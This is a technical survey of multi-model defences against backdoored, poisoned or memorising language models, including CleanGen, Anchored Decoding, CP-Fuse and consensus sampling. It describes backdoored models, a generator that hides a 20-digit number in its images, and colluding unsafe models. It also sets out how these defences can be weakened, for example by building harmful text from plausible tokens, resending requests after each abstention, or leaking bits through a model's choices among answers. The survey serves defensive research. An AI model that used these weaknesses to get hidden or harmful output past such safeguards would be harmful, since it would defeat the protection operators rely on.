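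Research on backdoors often deals with models that are confident only on rare prompts. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that backdoored models give the attacker's chosen text a very high probability when a trigger appears in the prompt, while a model without the same backdoor gives it a low one. Their method compares the two models' probabilities for each token. If the suspect model's probability is at least 20 times the clean model's, the method takes the token from the clean model instead.

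A model's extreme confidence in a token makes the token easier to flag under this rule, whereas it gives the token more influence in an average of logits. With the rule, the success rate of one attack fell from 77% to 3% and that of another from 65% to 2%, while the models' conversation scores barely changed. On prompts without a trigger, the clean model replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. However, because no probability can exceed 1, the rule never flags a token to which the clean model gives a probability above 5%, so an attacker could try to build harmful text from individually plausible tokens.

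*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a clean model only to detect backdoors. Many services already use a small model to draft tokens that a large one accepts or rejects, and the method checks the record of those decisions for signs of a backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) dilutes a backdoor by merging a clean model's weights into the affected model, which avoids running two models but requires access to the weights.

Models can also be averaged with a limit on how far the result diverges from the clean model. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) does this to prevent large models from copying copyrighted books. It uses a logarithmic pool of the large model and a small one trained only on openly licensed text, and recalculates the weights at every token to keep the pool's KL divergence from the small model within a budget. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. If the large model seems to have memorised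 the prompt, the budget starts below zero, and the small model may generate the first tokens alone.

Combining a 1.8-billion-parameter clean model with Llama 3.1 70B produced biographies in which 53% of claims were accurate, compared with 9% for the clean model alone. The same settings removed at least three quarters of Llama's excess copying.

The budget limits the damage from extreme logits. If the clean model gives "Sure" a probability of 1% and the first token has a budget of 0.1 (the lowest He and colleagues tried), the combination can't raise "Sure" above about 8%, whatever probability the other model gives it. With a budget of 1, the limit is about 36%. He and colleagues tested copying, not harmful requests, so it isn't known whether a budget small enough to preserve refusals would leave the larger model useful.

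## Consensus sampling, a combination built to preserve safety

Anchored Decoding needs one model that is known to be clean. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) had earlier proposed a method against copying that needs only two models, as long as they haven't both memorised the same work. Its users don't have to know which model memorised what. Consensus sampling later extended the idea from copying to any kind of unsafe output.

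### Keeping only what two models agree on

Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, then train a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models has never seen it and could reproduce it only by chance. The combination gives each whole answer the smaller of its two probabilities and normalises:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\min\big(q_1(y),\,q_2(y)\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \min\big(q_1(y),\,q_2(y)\big)$$

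Here $Z$ is the overlap between the models, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. Because the minimum never exceeds either model's probability, the combination produces an output from any given set at most $1/Z$ times as often as either model does. If the set consists of near-copies of one work, the model that never saw the work almost never produces one, so the combination rarely produces one.

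For example, suppose two models each recite a different memorised text half the time and are otherwise identical. Neither model ever recites the other's text, so the minimum of their probabilities is zero for both texts. The combination then produces only the outputs the models share, each at twice its original rate.

Vyas and colleagues tested a related sampler on a small image generator whose training data contained many copies of two extra pictures. The sampler draws images from a model trained on all the data and rejects any image to which this model assigns a much higher probability than at least one of the models trained on half the data. It rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy.

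They also tested two language models with 350 million parameters, combining them token by token. The guarantee loosened by an average of 0.228 bits per token, so over 100 tokens it would let the combination produce a passage about 7 million times as often as the model that never saw it. This hardly matters for copying, because at the average rate in the same test (3.2 bits per token) that model would produce a given 100-token passage about once in $2^{320}$ tries. Other risks don't shrink with length like this. If a safe model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, a bound 7 million times higher is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

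The guarantee is incomplete even for copying. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still enable word-for-word copying, because the guarantee doesn't cover a series of prompts or a single prompt built from a work's unprotected ideas.

### CP-Fuse

To make the method practical, Vyas and colleagues suggested combining the models at each token. One version, the equal-weight logarithmic pool, can still strongly favour memorised text once a memorised passage is under way. For example, if there are only two possible next words, and the model that memorised the passage gives the memorised word a probability of 99.9% while the other model gives it 10%, the pool gives it 91%.

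*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) fixed this by making the weights depend on the text so far. Its method, CP-Fuse, gives less weight to whichever model has assigned that text the higher probability. At each token, either the two models are expected to assign the extended text equal probability, or the model that assigned the text so far the lower probability determines the token alone. A long memorised passage is very probable under one model and very improbable under the other, so CP-Fuse tends to avoid generating it.

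Abad and colleagues deliberately overtrained models until they reproduced their training data. In the worst 5% of outputs, the overtrained Python models copied about 1,400 characters in a row. The token-level pool cut this to about 280 and CP-Fuse to about 70. CP-Fuse also solved 47% of the problems in one programming test, compared with 43% and 42% for the overtrained models. Like the earlier method, it assumes that no protected work appears in both halves of the data.

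### Three models, one of them unsafe

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a deliberate flaw in a long program. An unsafe model gives such an output a much higher probability than the other models do, so comparing their probabilities can reveal the harm. The method needs an assumption about how many models are safe, but it doesn't require knowing which ones are safe or defining "unsafe".

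In this invented example, models A and B are safe and model C is not.

| Answer | A | B | C | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.275 | 72% |
| Harmless answer | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.310 | 0.220 | 71% |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.010 | 3.3% |

A linear pool would have a risk of 30.7%, and an equal-weight logarithmic pool 8.9%. Kalai and colleagues begin with a simpler remedy, the pointwise median, which takes the median of the models' probabilities for each answer and then normalises. The medians here are 0.50, 0.39 and 0.01, so the risk is 1.1%. If most of the models are safe, the unsafe ones can't push the median above the highest probability any safe model gives. Kalai and colleagues prove that the median's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks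 divided by their overlap, which is 2.2% here.

However, nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median of whole answers, because normalising it means adding up the medians of every possible answer. Consensus sampling avoids this sum. Given $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are assumed safe, it works as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write a complete answer.
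2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the $s$ smallest of these, divided by the mean of all $k$.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

Suppose $k = 3$, $s = 2$, and the program picks model C, which writes the harmful answer. The two smallest probabilities for that answer are both 0.01 and the mean of all three is 0.307, so the program accepts it only 3.3% of the time. If A writes a refusal instead, the program accepts the refusal 72% of the time.

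With $R = 1$, the program abstains on 49.5% of requests and gives the harmful answer on 1%. With $R = 5$, it abstains on 3% and gives the harmful answer on 1.9%.

### Why the risk is bounded

Let $f(y)$ be the mean of all $k$ probabilities for an answer $y$, and $g(y)$ the mean of the $s$ smallest. In each round, the program draws $y$ with probability $f(y)$ and accepts it with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, so it returns $y$ with probability $g(y)$. Over at most $R$ rounds, it returns $y$ with probability at most $R\,g(y)$.

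Now take any set $U$ of unsafe answers, and let $J$ be the $s$ models with the lowest risks. For each answer, the $s$ smallest probabilities can't add up to more than the probabilities from the models in $J$. Therefore

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; R\sum_{y\in U} g(y) \;\le\; \frac{R}{s}\sum_{i\in J}\sum_{y\in U}p_i(y) \;=\; R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in J} r_i$$

The risk of consensus sampling is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. This bound holds for any distributions of the other models, including those with logits extreme enough to make averaging fail, and it doesn't require the safe models' distributions to overlap.

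The bound is useful only if the safe models' risk is well below $1/R$. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor in one model leaves the others safe on the prompt that triggers it, but a jailbreak that works on every model also raises the risks on the right-hand side of the bound.

The bound also covers just one request. Someone who sends the same request again after each abstention is in effect raising $R$.

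### The two 1%-risk models again

In the earlier counterexample, two models each had a risk of 1% but preferred different harmless answers, and their equal-weight logarithmic pool had a risk of 33%. Vyas and colleagues' normalised minimum has a risk of 98% in the same example, because the minimum before normalising is 0.0001 for each harmless answer and 0.01 for the harmful one.

Consensus sampling with $k = 2$ and $s = 1$ uses the same minimum but can abstain instead of normalising. It always accepts the harmful answer, on which the models agree, and accepts a harmless one about once in 5,000 draws.

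| Rounds allowed | Abstains | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.98% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 90.3% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 35.9% | 62.9% | 1.3% |

With one round, consensus sampling preserves the models' 1% risk of harmful output only because it nearly always abstains, which makes it almost useless, and 98% of the answers it does give are harmful. A developer who counted abstentions as safe would see no change from the original models, while one who measured safety only on returned answers would find it far less safe.

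If the developer knows that both models are safe, setting $s = 2$ is much better. The mean of the two smallest probabilities is then the mean of all of them, so the program accepts every answer and becomes a linear pool with a risk of 1%. Assuming fewer safe models than there are can therefore make the program reject many more answers.

### How often it abstains

Let $Z$ now be the sum of $g(y)$ over all answers, which is the chance that any one round ends in acceptance. The program abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. If most of the models are safe, their overlap sets a lower limit on $Z$.

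With three models of which two are safe, both safe models give each answer at least the smaller of their two probabilities. The middle one of the three probabilities is then at least that large, whatever the unsafe model does, so the mean of the two smallest is at least half as large. Adding up over all answers shows that $Z$ is at least half of the safe models' overlap. More generally, if the safe models overlap by $\Delta$,

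$$\text{abstention} \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big)^R \qquad \text{when } s > k/2$$

If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, the probability of abstention is at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% at $R = 10$ and 1% at $R = 44$. The risk also never exceeds $1/Z$ times the safest models' average risk. Here $1/Z$ is at most 10, so even at $R = 44$ the risk is at most 10 times that average, rather than 44 times.

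Kalai and colleagues prove that any other method that abstains no more often has a higher worst-case ratio of its risk to the safe models' risk, so the trade-off can't be improved in general. Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds, but with $s = 1$ a single hostile model can force the program to abstain every time by assigning zero probability to everything the others might write.

### Why long answers rarely overlap

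Small differences between models can add up over a long answer. Suppose two models are identical except that, wherever a comma is optional, one includes it 60% of the time and the other 40%. For an answer with one such choice, the overlap is 0.8. If the choices are independent, the overlap is about 0.04 after 100 of them and less than one in a billion after 1,000. Both models may be safe, but consensus sampling would almost never return an answer with 1,000 such choices.

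The overlap doesn't necessarily decline as answers get longer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model may stick to whichever convention it started with. If the first choice about commas determined all the later ones, the overlap would stay at 0.8 however long the answer was. Still, they call low overlap a crucial limitation of the method.

They suggest several ways to avoid frequent abstention. One is to use the method where the range of answers is narrow, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. Another is to have a small, trusted model write every answer, with large models supplying only short hints. A third is to multiply every acceptance probability by a constant such as 1,000 (up to a maximum of 1), which makes abstention much rarer but weakens the risk bound by the same factor.

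### The image experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the method with the image generator Janus-Pro-7B and 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator, and the third hid a 20-digit number in every image. People couldn't see any difference, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images.

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with the number |
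|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 1$ | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 2$ | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 3$ | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 4$ | 0% | 0% |

The 33% follows from the design, since the mixture picks the third source a third of the time. With 30 prompts, a 0% result is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%.

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check because the unsafe source was so simple. For each prompt, it gave one image probability 1 and every other image 0. The ordinary sources gave that image almost no probability, so the program had practically no chance of accepting it.

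The abstention rates were also predictable. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave their images no probability. This made the chance of acceptance in each round one half, which predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The observed rates are within the range that chance would produce with 30 prompts. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as designed on real image probabilities, but it doesn't show how often two independently trained generators would overlap.

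A cleverer source could stay closer to the ordinary distribution, but the theory limits how much it could leak. The output is the same as if the program had drawn $R$ answers from the safe models and let the unsafe ones influence only which of them it returned, if any. That is a choice among $R+1$ options, so each response can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or 2.3 bits at $R = 4$. At that rate, leaking the 67-bit number would take at least 29 responses.

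### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), published a month after consensus sampling, introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling to try to remove abstention. The method runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists up to $s$ of those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities the models assign to it, then returns the answer with the highest total.

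The paper assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe and that $Z$ is above zero. It proves that

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R\rho$$

where $\mu$ is the safe models' average risk and $\rho$ is the chance that the final step returns an unsafe answer. The paper treats the second term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks as $R$ grows. But when answers are long and $Z$ is tiny, $(1-Z)^R$ stays close to 1 for any practical $R$, so the bound is little better than $\rho$, which the proof doesn't limit.

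The final step can favour an unsafe model. In an example with $s = 2$ and $R = 2$, two safe models spread their probability over thousands of wordings and barely overlap, while a third, unsafe model always writes the same harmful answer. Both rounds will almost certainly fail, and the shortlist then contains both rejected answers. With $k-s = 1$, the program returns whichever answer has the highest probability under any single model. The harmful answer has probability 1 under the unsafe model, so the program returns it whenever either round drew it, which happens 56% of the time. A plain mixture would return it 33% of the time, and consensus sampling would almost never return it.

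The paper's experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering probability distributions taken from three Qwen models. A response counted as safe if a safe model had written it, regardless of its content. The table gives percentages of all requests, and the columns for unsafe models are calculated by subtracting the other outcomes from 100%.

| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model | Abstained | Unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model | Unsafe model |
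|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half unsafe | 15.8 | 72.5 | 11.7 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents the reliable version as a large gain in safety, with the average safe rate rising from 12.6% to 77.4%, but that rate counts every abstention as a failure. A larger share of the reliable version's answers came from safe models, but it also returned an unsafe model's answer about twice as often. It is the better choice only where failing to answer is nearly as bad as answering harmfully.

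### Tests on text

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran consensus sampling on language models as a baseline for their own methods. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five on bad medical advice and one on good advice, and taught all six to end their answers with a joke. The joke represents a useful skill that every dataset teaches. Consensus sampling used $s = 1$ and up to 20 rounds. An AI judge decided which advice was bad, and the table gives counts out of 320 medical requests.

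| Method | Answered | Bad advice | Ended with a joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 320 | 3 | 0 |
| Averaging the six models' weight changes | 320 | 43 | 268 |
| Minimum at each token | 320 | 22 | 257 |
| Base-relative minimum at each token | 320 | 5 | 251 |
| Consensus sampling | 89 | 2 | 81 |

Consensus sampling gave little bad advice even when five of the six models were bad, but it left 72% of the requests unanswered. In another test, one model began its answers with a different word from the other, and consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because this harmless difference removed practically all the overlap between the models' output distributions.

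A third test shows the effect of length more directly, because it used the same four models for short and long answers. With $s = 1$, consensus sampling returned about 90% of the short answers, which classified a user's request, but only one or two of 80 medical answers. When three of the four models were benign and Narang and colleagues set $s = 3$, it returned 78 of the 80 medical answers, and only one was bad. To choose that setting, the developer has to know that three models are safe. If three of the four models were bad, the risk bound at $s = 3$ would depend on an average that includes two of the bad ones.

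Narang and colleagues' own methods check agreement at each token, so they almost always return an answer, but they lose the guarantee. With three bad models and one benign one, the token-level minimum gave bad advice on 13 of 80 requests, compared with three for the benign model alone. Normalising after every token gives bad answers back some of the probability that the benign model had removed.

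The base-relative minimum did better, with three bad answers out of 80. It changes a token's probability from the original model's value only if every fine-tuned model moves it in the same direction, and it uses the smallest of their changes. With two fine-tuned models, this equals the pointwise median of those two and the original. The median is easy to compute here because a vocabulary is small enough to sum over. The rule uses the original model's probability wherever the fine-tuned models disagree on the direction, so it depends on the original model being safe, as it was in this test (one bad answer out of 80).

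They also tried a looser rule, which gives each token the third-highest of the four models' probabilities. It keeps a skill that only three of the models have learned, but also a fault that three of them share. Bad answers rose from one in 80 with one bad model to 13 with two and 36 with three. (*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses a related approach, a majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, to certify that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change the output.)

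To avoid running several models at once, Narang and colleagues trained a single model on answers generated with the base-relative rule. In the four-model tests, this model gave two to four bad answers out of 80, about the same as the rule itself. In the six-model test, it gave 12 bad answers out of 320, while the rule gave five, though differences in how the researchers ran and judged the two may explain part of the gap.
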